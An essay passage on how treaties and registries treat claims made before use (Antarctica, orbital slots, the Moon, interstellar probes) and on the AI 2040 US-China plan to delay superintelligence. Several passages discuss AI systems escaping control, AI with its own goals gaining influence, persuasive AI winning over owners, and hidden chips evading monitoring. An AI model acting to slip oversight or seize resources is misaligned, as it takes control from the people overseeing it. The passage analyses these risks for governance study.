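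European governments recognised African rulers as sovereign largely because a treaty ceding sovereignty was useful only if the signer had sovereignty to give. Some rulers used this recognition to protect their territory, since Europeans needed their knowledge of where one kingdom ended and the next began. No African ruler had a vote at the Berlin Conference. In Article 6 of the treaty signed there, the powers promised to watch over "the preservation of the native tribes" and improve their conditions, but Africans had no way to enforce the promise. The result was Leopold's rule in the Congo, the region the treaty mainly concerned.

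The partition worked fairly well as an agreement among rivals. Britain, France and Germany divided most of Africa without fighting each other over it before 1914. An agreement on space could succeed in the same sense and still be unjust, if the few states able to launch probes divided the stars among themselves. Countries without rockets, people not yet born and any digital minds that the owners later created there would have no say.

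## Antarctica, orbital slots and the Moon: rules for claims made before use

In the twentieth century, governments wrote rules for three places that most of them could not yet use. They froze all territorial claims in Antarctica. They gave priority for orbital slots to whoever filed first, but set a deadline for launching. They banned national ownership of the Moon and the rest of outer space, but did not settle whether a company may keep what it extracts there. A state that paused for moral reflection would fare very differently under each set of rules.

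### Seven claims that stopped growing

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists them as Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. International law gives weight to what a state does in a territory, much as the rule of effective occupation did on African coasts, so all three opened bases there to strengthen their claims. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, and in 1953 British marines pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

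These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in 1961 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one (United Nations, 1961).

The article neither recognises nor cancels the claims, so every government could tell its voters that it had given up nothing. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that none of the seven has renounced its claim and the United States and Russia still say they have a right to make one.

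This is close to ideal for a country that wants to wait. Before 1959, Argentina would have weakened its claim by closing its bases. Under the treaty, it could close them all for a century without weakening its legal claim, provided the treaty lasted. Britain could build ten new bases in the meantime and gain no legal advantage.

### What can change in 2048

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty didn't mention mining. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, its members agreed on a convention that would have allowed some mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to join it. In 1991 the members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which came into force in 1998 and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

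The protocol's mining ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. The protocol only becomes somewhat easier to amend then. Until 2048, changing the ban requires the agreement of every country with decision rights under the treaty. From 2048, any one of those countries can call a conference to review the protocol. A majority of all members could then adopt an amendment, as long as that majority included three quarters of the 26 countries that had decision rights in 1991. The amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the countries that currently have decision rights had ratified it, including all 26 original ones. Any amendment lifting the ban must also contain binding rules for deciding whether and how mining could go ahead.

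Each of the 26 can therefore block mining by declining to ratify. But if a conference adopts an amendment and it hasn't taken effect within three years, any member can withdraw from the protocol with two years' notice. A country that wanted to mine could leave in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if most of the others had already voted for a change.

This design is useful for anyone planning a long pause, because the restriction continues unless nearly everyone agrees to end it. It would also worry people who fear a pause might never end, because a minority that liked the ban, or just liked having a veto, could keep it in place for centuries.

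### Why the freeze held

In 1959, no country had much to gain by taking more land in Antarctica. Nobody knew of minerals there that were worth the cost of digging through ice averaging about two kilometres thick, and supplying even a small base was expensive. The rivalry on the Peninsula also showed that countries could easily stumble into a fight over land.

Cheating was also easy to detect, because the Antarctic Treaty opens every station to inspection at all times. The treaty dates from the nuclear test moratorium. In the Geneva talks of that period, the Soviet Union was resisting inspections of its own territory, but it accepted inspectors in Antarctica, presumably because it had little to hide there.

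The Antarctic Treaty's success is only modest evidence that states would respect a freeze on claims to something they badly wanted, because Antarctica had so little value and was so easy to inspect. Mining there may one day become profitable enough to test the treaty. A freeze on claims to other star systems would begin in similar conditions, but it would be harder to maintain once transformative AI made those systems reachable. Inspectors could visit launch sites but could hardly inspect a probe after launch.

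Governments have also found ways to protect themselves in case the treaty fails. The United States keeps a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet. China opened its fifth station in 2024, and three of the five stand on land Australia claims. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in 1978. None of this can strengthen a legal claim while Article IV applies, but if the treaty collapsed, countries with people, runways and fuel already in place would be in a much better position.

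Suppose a station costs $20 million a year and the treaty has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing in any year. The station is then worth its cost as a hedge only if being there when the treaty collapsed would be worth more than roughly $20 billion. Few stations would be worth that much, but they have other benefits. Besides supporting science, they help countries gain influence, because a country that joined after 1959 gets a say in decisions only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. NTI counts 57 members, of which 29 have decision rights.

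A state that stayed away altogether would keep any legal claim it had, but might have no practical way of enforcing it. A state that joined later and did no research would also have no vote on what happened after 2048. Neither problem would be serious for a country pausing out of moral doubt, since it could keep a research station open without committing itself to anything irreversible.

### A queue for orbits

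Satellites interfere with one another when they use the same radio frequencies too close together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, manages this with a queue. A government files the frequencies and orbits that it or one of its companies plans to use, and the filing gets a priority date. Anyone who files later has to coordinate with those ahead in the queue and avoid interfering with them.

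Priority is most valuable in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites there usually need to be a couple of degrees apart, so the best positions, known as slots, are scarce. In a 1976 declaration, several equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of this orbit above them as their territory. They feared that richer countries would fill the orbit before they could launch anything. Other governments ignored the declaration.

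Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, used the queue instead, filing for 16 slots around 1990. Intelsat, the international consortium that carried much of the world's satellite traffic, complained that Tonga meant to rent them out. Tonga gave up most of its filings but kept six slots, then leased positions to foreign operators.

This anticipatory claim by a small country shows why the ITU worries about "paper satellites", which exist only in filings. A filing costs far less than a satellite, so a government can reserve far more than it expects to use. The government can secure the claim first and decide later whether to spend much money on it, as European powers did with treaties in Africa.

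Under ITU rules, an operator has to begin using its frequencies within seven years of filing, or the filing lapses. This means keeping a working satellite in the right orbit for 90 days. Operators have sometimes moved an old satellite into a slot for a few months to satisfy the rule. A single satellite used to be enough to secure the rights for a constellation of thousands. Since 2019, operators in the main commercial bands have also had to launch 10 per cent of a constellation within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all of it within 14. If they fall short, the ITU reduces the filing to reflect what they have launched.

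A country that paused before launching a satellite could wait several years, but not decades, without losing its claim to an orbital slot. A country that already had a satellite in operation could suspend its use for up to three years and keep its rights to the slot.

The ITU makes one exception for countries that aren't ready to use a slot. In the 1980s, after pressure from developing countries, it reserved at least one geostationary slot for every member in certain frequency bands. Countries don't have to launch anything to keep their slots, and many have never used them. The ITU could divide the orbit in advance because it knew how many members it had and roughly how many satellites would fit.

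### A million satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each, according to SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*, which is based on documents in the ITU's database. Rwanda had filed for a larger constellation, of more than 300,000 satellites, in 2021, although the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called China's constellation filings the largest on record.

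A month later SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as solar-powered data centres. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. The Chinese deadlines below follow from the ITU's general rules, and the American ones come from IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

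| | CTC-1 and CTC-2 | SpaceX's Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 193,428 | up to 1,000,000 |
| First satellite | end of 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10 per cent | end of 2034 | November 2035 |
| Half | end of 2037 | November 2038 |
| All | end of 2039 | November 2040 |

About 17,000 satellites are operating in orbit. If SpaceX reached the halfway mark on time, it would then have to launch 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day, to meet its last deadline. China would need to average almost 14,000 a year from the date of filing. At the rate of its 92 launches in 2025, a national record, each rocket would have to carry about 150 satellites.

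Numbers like these suggest that the filings are mostly about keeping options open. Grey (2026) argues in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* that the scale of China's application alone shows it is no near-term plan. Hill points out in *Weekly Wrap* that China registered the institute behind CTC-1 and CTC-2 only on 30 December. A Chinese expert quoted by Space Daily defended the filings, saying that international coordination normally starts two to seven years before launch and that not every satellite listed would necessarily fly. This is a reasonable defence of filing early, but the expert also concedes that China has asked for more than it may need.

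The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX asked for an exemption from the usual launch schedule, which gives an operator six years to launch half of its satellites and nine to launch the rest. SpaceX also asked to be excused from posting a bond, money that an operator forfeits if it fails to launch. Together these exemptions would have let it hold the licence indefinitely at little cost. The FCC instead set a slower schedule that matches the ITU's, and IBTimes UK reports that missing a deadline would void the authorisation.

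Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. The objections concerned collisions, failures to dispose of dead satellites and falling debris, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). These are mostly harms to people who already use space or study it, and nobody in the proceeding represented a country that might want the same orbits in fifty years.

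The queue may also protect latecomers less than it seems to. Starmind's satellites would communicate mainly by laser, which the ITU doesn't regulate. TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* explains that the FCC's approval covers only certain backup radio links. No international body decides how many satellites may physically occupy a band of altitudes, so once hundreds of thousands are there, anyone arriving later has to fit around them.

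SpaceX's application described the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star. A million satellites would capture a negligible part of the Sun's output, but a company hoping to build a Dyson swarm would presumably begin in much the same way, with a national licence and a schedule that included penalties for going slowly.

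### Owning the ice but not the crater

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes space "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I guarantees every state the freedom to explore and use space, including free access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty doesn't specify whether someone who digs up lunar ice or asteroid metal owns it.

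A second treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, tried to postpone this question. It called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to create an international system for managing them once mining was about to become feasible. States would have had time to decide what was fair before anyone could profit. But the major space powers stayed out, and *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the British left-wing think tank Common Wealth, counts only 17 ratifications after Saudi Arabia's recent withdrawal.

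Some countries have passed laws that let them license their own companies without waiting for an international agreement. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, which the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes as the first in Europe. The United Arab Emirates and Japan followed.

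The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, apply the same interpretation to cooperation on the Moon, stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The accords are non-binding and cover only governments' civil activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), which reports that Portugal became the 60th signatory in January 2026. VietnamPlus' *US welcomes Vietnam’s accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration* (2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October. China and Russia have not signed, and are gathering partners for their own lunar research station.

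People who think extraction is lawful often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no country owns the sea. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union brought back lunar samples and treated them as their own, and no government objected. They argue that the freedom to use space would be worth little if nobody could keep anything they found.

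Critics reply that taking a few hundred kilograms of rock for scientists is a weak precedent for industrial mining. Common Wealth argues that until recently the treaty was understood to forbid every form of appropriation, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. If the United States protects a company's title to lunar ice, it exercises a kind of national authority over the ice. Some libertarian writers accept private ownership of land too, because Article II mentions only national appropriation. But the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government that approved a private claim to a crater could hardly deny responsibility for it.

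The fishing comparison seems right for small amounts. It becomes less convincing as the share taken grows, because lunar ice, unlike fish, is not replenished on any useful timescale. Someone who removes all the ice from a crater has taken what made it worth having, so it matters little who owns the crater afterward.

Safety zones raise a similar difficulty. Under the accords, a state announces an area where other people's activities could interfere with its own, and others are expected to coordinate before entering. This makes practical sense because a lander's exhaust throws up dust and gravel fast enough to damage distant equipment. The Outer Space Treaty also already requires states to consult about harmful interference. The accords say that zones should be temporary, be no larger than the operation requires, and respect free access.

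A zone around a mine, however, could last as long as the mine does. Common Wealth regards the zones as areas of exclusion in practice. A newcomer could land elsewhere on an ordinary lunar plain, but at the south pole the ice and near-constant sunlight are found in only a few places, and the United States and China both want to work there. NASA plans a landing in 2028, and China plans a base by the mid-2030s. If the first to arrive put a zone around the best site and kept operating, the second would have free access to it only in theory.

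### How long each rule lets a state wait

An example shows how the three designs treat delay. Suppose two states could share a deposit equally, and each can extract a tenth of it a year. One pauses and the other doesn't. Under the freeze, neither can take anything until both agree. Under the deadline, each has registered half of the deposit and must start work within seven years. Under free extraction, each keeps whatever it extracts.

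| Length of the pause | Share kept under a freeze | Share kept under a seven-year deadline | Share kept under free extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 50% | nothing | nothing |

The freeze protects the state that pauses because it also makes its rival wait. But nobody benefits from the deposit in the meantime, and the impatient state has the strongest reason to leave the agreement. The deadline leaves fairly ample time for a state that needs a few years to think, and it stops anyone from registering everything and using none of it. But it would force a civilisation that wanted to reflect for centuries to start exploiting its share or give it up. A longer deadline would give such a civilisation more time, but it would also help speculators.

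Replacing ownership with temporary leases doesn't remove this pressure. In a 2022 paper for the Adam Smith Institute, Rebecca Lowe proposed that an international committee rent out lunar land for limited periods to people who show they can improve it, according to Common Wealth. The time limits would keep a bad allocation from becoming permanent, but an applicant who wanted to leave the land alone while deciding what it should be used for would be unlikely to qualify.

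Free extraction penalises waiting only where rivals can take much of what is available. The Moon's surface is nearly as large as Asia, so today a state could pause for decades and still find plenty of ordinary rock. But the distinction between a place and its resources would disappear if machines could take a whole planet apart. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, building a Dyson swarm uses up much of Mercury. A state that did this could argue that it had extracted resources without ever claiming the planet, and that other states were still free to visit what was left.

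Even the Outer Space Treaty's ban on ownership depends on states choosing to stay in the treaty. Any party can leave with a year's notice, so a state relying on the ban during a long reflection might have only that year to respond to another's withdrawal.

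## Claiming resources now and deciding their use later

A state that relies on a treaty to keep its position while it reflects can lose that position if others leave the treaty. It could instead keep competing by growing its economy, updating its weapons and launching probes as early as anyone else, and postpone only the decision about how to use the resources it gains. If this works, states can reflect without falling behind.

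The post *To reduce astronomical waste* favours waiting for faster probes. A commenter objected that rivals would launch first and take the space around the star of whoever waited. A power that claims resources now and decides their use later avoids this by launching at the same time as its rivals.

### Copying whatever rivals do

The theory behind this strategy is named after a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

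In 2019 Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems and as effective at acquiring influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI systems, so people should keep 99 per cent on average. The assumption is that whatever plan an AI has for shaping the distant future, an equally rich group of people has a similar plan that wins them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for almost any purpose.

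The same reasoning applies to rival states. A state that hasn't decided what it values can still build the factories, defences and probes its rivals build, because these are useful for nearly any goal. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone lists aims that any spacefaring civilisation would probably share, including safety from extinction, avoiding war and not squandering resources. He would rather work on these than choose a final moral goal, partly because he gives humanity only a 10 to 30 per cent chance of answering all the hard questions that choice depends on.

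In the board-game proof, however, the player who copies also moves first. A power that copies its rival's inventions moves second, and it can copy only those it can see. The delay alone can put it at a large disadvantage. If two otherwise equal economies double every year and one is always six months behind, the one behind has 41 per cent of their combined output. If they double every month, it has 1.5 per cent.

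Christiano discusses several ways his assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to make a powerful AI do what they want. A group that couldn't do this would have to either use weaker AI than its rivals or lose control of its own. The long reflection is supposed to begin after engineers have solved this problem, so this exception matters less here than in a race to build the first powerful AI systems.

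Another exception is that people care about the present. If one of two equal powers sets aside a fifth of its resources for its citizens' comfort and its rival invests everything, the first power has only 44 per cent of the resources left to compete for the future. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the more patient side, which leaves the rest of his argument intact. In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, if people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term. The loss is also one-time only if the power sets its consumption aside at the start. If it consumes a fifth of its output every year, it grows more slowly every year.

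People are also fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. If reflection depends on living people talking to one another over generations, they would need somewhere safe to do it throughout, while a rival that left its decisions to machines could spread those machines across many stars.

Christiano added in the comments that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong values because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A power that plans to decide later how to use its resources has to avoid this mistake until it decides.

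### Reflecting while the probes travel

Interstellar journeys are so long that a civilisation could launch first and do much of its thinking before anything arrived. A probe travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light takes *D*/*v* years to cover *D* light years, and a radio or laser message takes *D* years. The message arrives before the probe if the people at home finish reflecting within

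*R* = *D*(1/*v* − 1)

years of the launch.

| Target | At 80 per cent of light speed | At 99 per cent | At 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star 10 light years away | 2.5 years | five weeks | four days |
| Star 1,000 light years away | 250 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| Star 50,000 light years away | 12,500 years | 500 years | 50 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy (2.5 million light years) | 625,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

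The formula ignores the expansion of the universe, which is reasonable for Andromeda but not for galaxies billions of light years away. Competition still reduces the time available for reflection. If a power raises its probes' speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed to beat a rival, it has a tenth as long to think.

The journey to most galaxies would be long enough for the centuries of reflection that Ord has in mind, but a civilisation would reach nearby stars first, and those journeys would be too short. Digital minds might help if they could think a million times as fast as people, because they could then do ten million years of thinking in ten years. But people would have to act on conclusions that machines had reached without them, which MacAskill thinks is reckless. Reaching their own conclusions would take people longer than ten years.

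They could have it if the probe waited on arrival. Suppose reflection takes 1,000 years and the target is the star 1,000 light years away. At 99 per cent of light speed, the probe lands after 1,010 years. The message with the conclusions of the reflection arrives after 2,000, so the probe waits for 990 years. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so the wait would waste roughly a ten-millionth of its light. Meanwhile, the probe could build solar collectors, defences and an antenna large enough to receive signals from home. If a rival had landed in the same system or galaxy, the probe would also have to keep claiming territory while it waited.

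Andrew Kao suggests, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the travellers could carry out the long reflection during their journey. They might be in transit for thousands or even billions of years, and would be free to organise their society as they liked. They would also have more time than the people at home. At 99 per cent of light speed, a ship's clocks run at about a seventh of the normal rate, so a journey to Andromeda would last about 360,000 years for those on board, while people at home would have 25,000 years before sending their message. But the travellers on each ship would be reflecting largely on their own. Those heading for distant galaxies in opposite directions might never be able to compare their conclusions, and so could not point out each other's mistakes.

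Reflection might also show that nobody should have settled space. Kao answers that the travellers could turn back or, in the worst case, destroy themselves. Turning back would be difficult for probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's, which get their speed from launchers at home and carry only enough fuel to stop. Self-destruction would undo a power's own claim, but it would leave the galaxy to any rival whose probe was on its way.

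### Whose reflection would count

Postponing the use of resources lets their owner change its mind, but gives nobody else a say. If one power holds 90 per cent of the galaxies when reflection ends, it alone will decide how they are used. When copying works perfectly, everyone keeps the share they started with, so the initial distribution of wealth and military power would determine how much each group's moral conclusions mattered. A small country that discovered the truth about ethics might still have to persuade a large one to act on it.

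The best answer is to agree on shares before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two powers each have a 50 per cent chance of taking everything, and each values a share *s* of the galaxies at √*s*, so that a second half is worth less to it than the first. Racing is then worth 0.5 to each on average, while an equal split is worth about 0.71, so both should agree to the split. Once one of them knows it has won, it has no selfish reason to agree, because it would be giving up a future worth 1 for one worth 0.71. The argument also fails for a power that values every galaxy equally, since the race and the split are both worth 0.5 to it, though it may still want to avoid the waste of racing.

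If people reflect slowly while competition continues at full speed, the chance of a fair bargain may pass before they have made much progress. Rivals would probably have to agree quickly on how to divide resources, and take their time only in deciding how to use them.

A disadvantage of such a bargain is that secure ownership would remove competitive pressure, which now helps weed out groups whose beliefs are badly wrong, at least where the mistakes make them poorer or weaker. Someone who never thought seriously about ethics would keep their galaxies as securely as someone who thought carefully for a thousand years.

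Rivals could also influence each other's conclusions. A power with very persuasive AI might win over the owners of a galaxy while they were still deciding what to do with it, and so gain the galaxy without sending a probe. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact, but they would miss arguments and experiences that might have shown them where they were wrong.

### Agents that already have goals

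A power that postpones its moral decisions must still instruct whatever runs its factories and defends its stars in the meantime. Dai sees a tension between obedience and success. An AI that follows its owners' instructions even when they are mistaken may lose to one that simply pursues a goal as well as it can, and people cannot copy a plan too subtle for them to understand.

Christiano answered that the instructions could be very broad. Owners would tell the AI to make money and ensure that they stayed in control of the company and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company because cars are profitable. Dai suspected that Christiano's wording hid the problem by describing narrow instructions when discussing safety and broad ones when discussing competitiveness. Christiano denied this, saying that the narrow examples were methods for training AI and that the finished system would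 know as much about acquiring resources as its rivals did. His answer depends largely on whether an AI can be that capable and still hand over control when its owners ask for it.

Giving an AI even a broad instruction to gain influence means deciding some moral questions in advance. The AI may need to take planets apart, including any that have simple life. It may create billions of digital workers before anyone knows whether they can suffer. If people later concluded on reflection that these methods were wrong, the damage would already be done, but a power that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals.

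Carrying instructions for later reflection hardly slows a probe, so competition to settle other stars should give only a slight advantage to those who expand without reflecting. Caution could be a much greater disadvantage earlier, while economies are still growing in the Solar System. Industry would have to double about 30 times to capture all of the Sun's energy. If two powers start with equal industry, and one doubles its industry every year while the more careful one takes 10 per cent longer over each doubling, the careful one will have only 13 per cent of their combined industry after 30 years.

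The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more general form of this danger in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He worries that good values may be inherently worse at competing than "locust-like" ones, which favour growth and power for their own sake. Someone who cares about beauty or preventing suffering must eventually spend resources on these, while someone who values only expansion can keep investing everything. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith thinks good values could lose out even after people had learned to control AI, and that failures of strategy-stealing are a deeper threat than the waste from conflict.

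Like Hanson's colonists, a power can postpone pursuing beauty until there is nothing left to claim. Preventing suffering is harder to postpone, because nothing its owners decide afterwards can undo what a digital worker suffers during the race. A power that copied its rivals' methods completely might therefore commit the wrongs it had wanted time to think about. It could avoid this without falling behind only if its rivals accepted the same limits on their methods.

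A long race might also change the people who had planned to reflect. After decades of treating expansion as a matter of survival, a government would have generals, companies and voters who wanted to continue, and they could always point to another rival or another galaxy as a reason. If AI systems handled the competition, most people could stay out of it and spend their time on other things, including moral philosophy, provided that the AI systems protected them well enough for them to ignore the competition.

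### Whether the new owners would listen

If reflection ends well and the people at home send instructions to Andromeda, whoever is there may not want to obey. The people at home would learn of a refusal at least five million years after sending the instructions, and any force they then sent would need another 2.5 million years to arrive.

This objection is serious if the colonists are ordinary people, who would have children and interests of their own, but weaker if they are machines whose instructions stay the same over a long journey. Their designers could program them to hold the galaxy for the people at home and follow only messages with a valid cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key.

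The danger would then be at home, because anyone who stole the key or seized the government that held it could command every galaxy at once. Several groups could each hold part of the key, so that most of them had to approve any message, but a few groups might then block decisions indefinitely. Rivals would also find it hard to check how a probe would respond to a future message unless they had their own guards on board.

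An owner could avoid some of these problems by sending a trusted delegate on each ship, perhaps a digital copy of a person, with authority to decide how to use the resources. The delegate would not need to wait for a message and could take local conditions into account. But thousands of copies in different galaxies might reach many different conclusions, with no way to correct the bad ones.

### Whether anyone would honour the claims

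The essay *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the belief that people who own shares in AI companies today may one day exchange them for galaxies. Property depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and advanced AI would be more powerful than any present owner, court or government. The Spanish could take the Aztecs' gold because the Spanish army was stronger. Several AI systems might respect each other's property to avoid fighting, but they would have no obvious reason to respect human property too. Even an AI that respected human contracts might easily persuade people to sign everything away.

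An AI that cared about humanity might not help the owners either. According to the essay, there is no reason it should preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. This objection to early claims applies even in a good future, since moral reflection might conclude that the first claimants deserved nothing special.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay that the survival of property is one of many possible outcomes. He agreed that nobody would get anything if AI escaped control. But he argued that companies currently train AI to follow written rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law, and there may be little time to replace these rules before AI becomes superintelligent. The politicians and executives overseeing it would mostly be rich people with an interest in keeping the existing order. Money could then remain valuable because nobody had managed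 to abolish it. Another commenter doubted this, pointing out that new elites have often replaced old ones during major technological changes, as industrialists replaced the landed aristocracy.

Alexander's reply makes it easier to believe that ownership could survive the arrival of superintelligence, but a long reflection requires it to survive for centuries more. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists assumptions behind the prediction that wise investors will end up owning galaxies. Two of them are that others will respect private property indefinitely and on any scale, and that people can still invest sensibly when other minds are far more capable than theirs. A shareholder who planned to reflect for a thousand years would be relying on both assumptions.

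The doubts are strongest about claims that exist only on paper. Leopold kept Katanga because Britain chose to respect a map, and a power with only a registered title to Andromeda would need the same restraint from every rival able to get there. It would depend less on that restraint if its machines already occupied the galaxy and, as Hanson expects, settled defenders can hold off invaders from other stars.

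Nobody knows whether defence will be that easy. A Dyson swarm is large, thin and slow to move, so someone might be able to wreck it from far away. If physics allows a weapon whose destruction spreads at the speed of light, no defence would help. An owner who has put off using a galaxy also has more to lose from an attack than one who has already enjoyed it for a thousand years. If the chance of losing the galaxy is one in a thousand each year, the owner has a 37 per cent chance of still holding it after reflecting for 1,000 years. If the yearly chance of loss is one in ten thousand, the chance of still holding it rises to 90 per cent.

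A reflective power that claims resources before deciding how to use them therefore needs less from its rivals, but it still depends on them. They don't have to stop, wait or agree about ethics, but they must be unable or unwilling to seize its resources, and they must not gain too much from secret technology or from methods it refuses to use. A power much weaker than its rivals could not ensure any of this by itself. A strong one might, but it would have to keep racing for as long as they did.

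## An agreed delay: the AI 2040 plan and guards on space probes

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would slow everyone down together, rather than leave a cautious power to keep up with its rivals. One is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The other would put an AI guard on every probe that leaves the Solar System.

### The deal

Kokotajlo's team set out the deal, called Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The scenario, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Without the deal, AI companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030.

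Kokotajlo explains the main terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies must not let AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, and they must publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries can then catch up, which he wants because he fears one project might otherwise gain an overwhelming lead. Each government regulates its own companies but can check what the other's companies are doing.

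Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the two governments track chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments tell them to supply only licensed customers. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which the other side's inspectors can enter. The monitoring equipment is one or two years from being ready.

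The two governments then raise the permitted level of AI ability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Under the plan, the economy still grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. Countries agree to let output double no more than once a year, and they enforce this limit with tradable permits for computing power. Alexander explains that the plan limits growth as well as AI because, if two equal economies grew at 150 and 100 per cent a year, the faster one would be about nine times as large as the other after ten years.

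This limit protects a country that grows as fast as the deal allows, but a country that stopped growing would soon fall far behind a rival whose output doubled every year. Plan A would therefore let a country be careful about AI without falling behind, but a country that wanted to stop growing while it reflected would still need the others to stop too.

### What either side could hide

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a government secretly used the other 1.5 per cent to train the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. To check this, Kokotajlo's team imagined a Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much electricity it would need and how it would get smuggled chips.

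The tracked chips would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones. If progress were proportional to computing power, the tracked data centres working together could do ten years of the hidden project's work in less than two months. A government that openly broke the deal might therefore be more dangerous than one that cheated in secret. Kokotajlo uses similar reasoning to answer people who think the deal would be too easy to evade. He argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in months, which makes having no deal even more frightening.

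Given these estimates, Alexander thinks the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before a hidden project could succeed. Algorithms keep improving, so people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a university's computers, and preventing that could take authoritarian controls. Treaties also tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

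A decade or two is much shorter than the centuries Ord had in mind for the long reflection. The scenario makes a longer delay possible by giving AI systems final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers in about 2040, once people are very certain that these systems share their aims. Alexander thinks humanity should then wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the AI systems say they need that long.

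### Destroying the computers

If the deal collapsed, the pause could turn out worse than no pause, because rivals would start racing again with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo suggests that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. The chips in these data centres could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. Each side would expect retaliation if it destroyed or seized the other's data centres. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive, because otherwise governments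 might threaten it over something as minor as a tariff.

Davidson doubts that a government would destroy its rival's computers if it expected to lose its own. Suppose that a country's new data centres make up a fraction *e* of everything it values, and that letting its rival go ahead carries a probability *q* of being dominated and losing everything. If the attack reliably stops the rival, it is worthwhile only when *q* is greater than *e*. Early on, *e* might be 5 per cent, and a one-in-ten chance of domination would justify the attack. Once the country relied on AI for 60 per cent of what it valued, the same chance would no longer be enough, so the threat becomes less believable as the deal makes both countries richer.

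Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a new American president who thinks the safety problems are solved, while other governments are too unsure to wreck the world economy. He still prefers that outcome to the present race because people would have had several more years to study the dangers.

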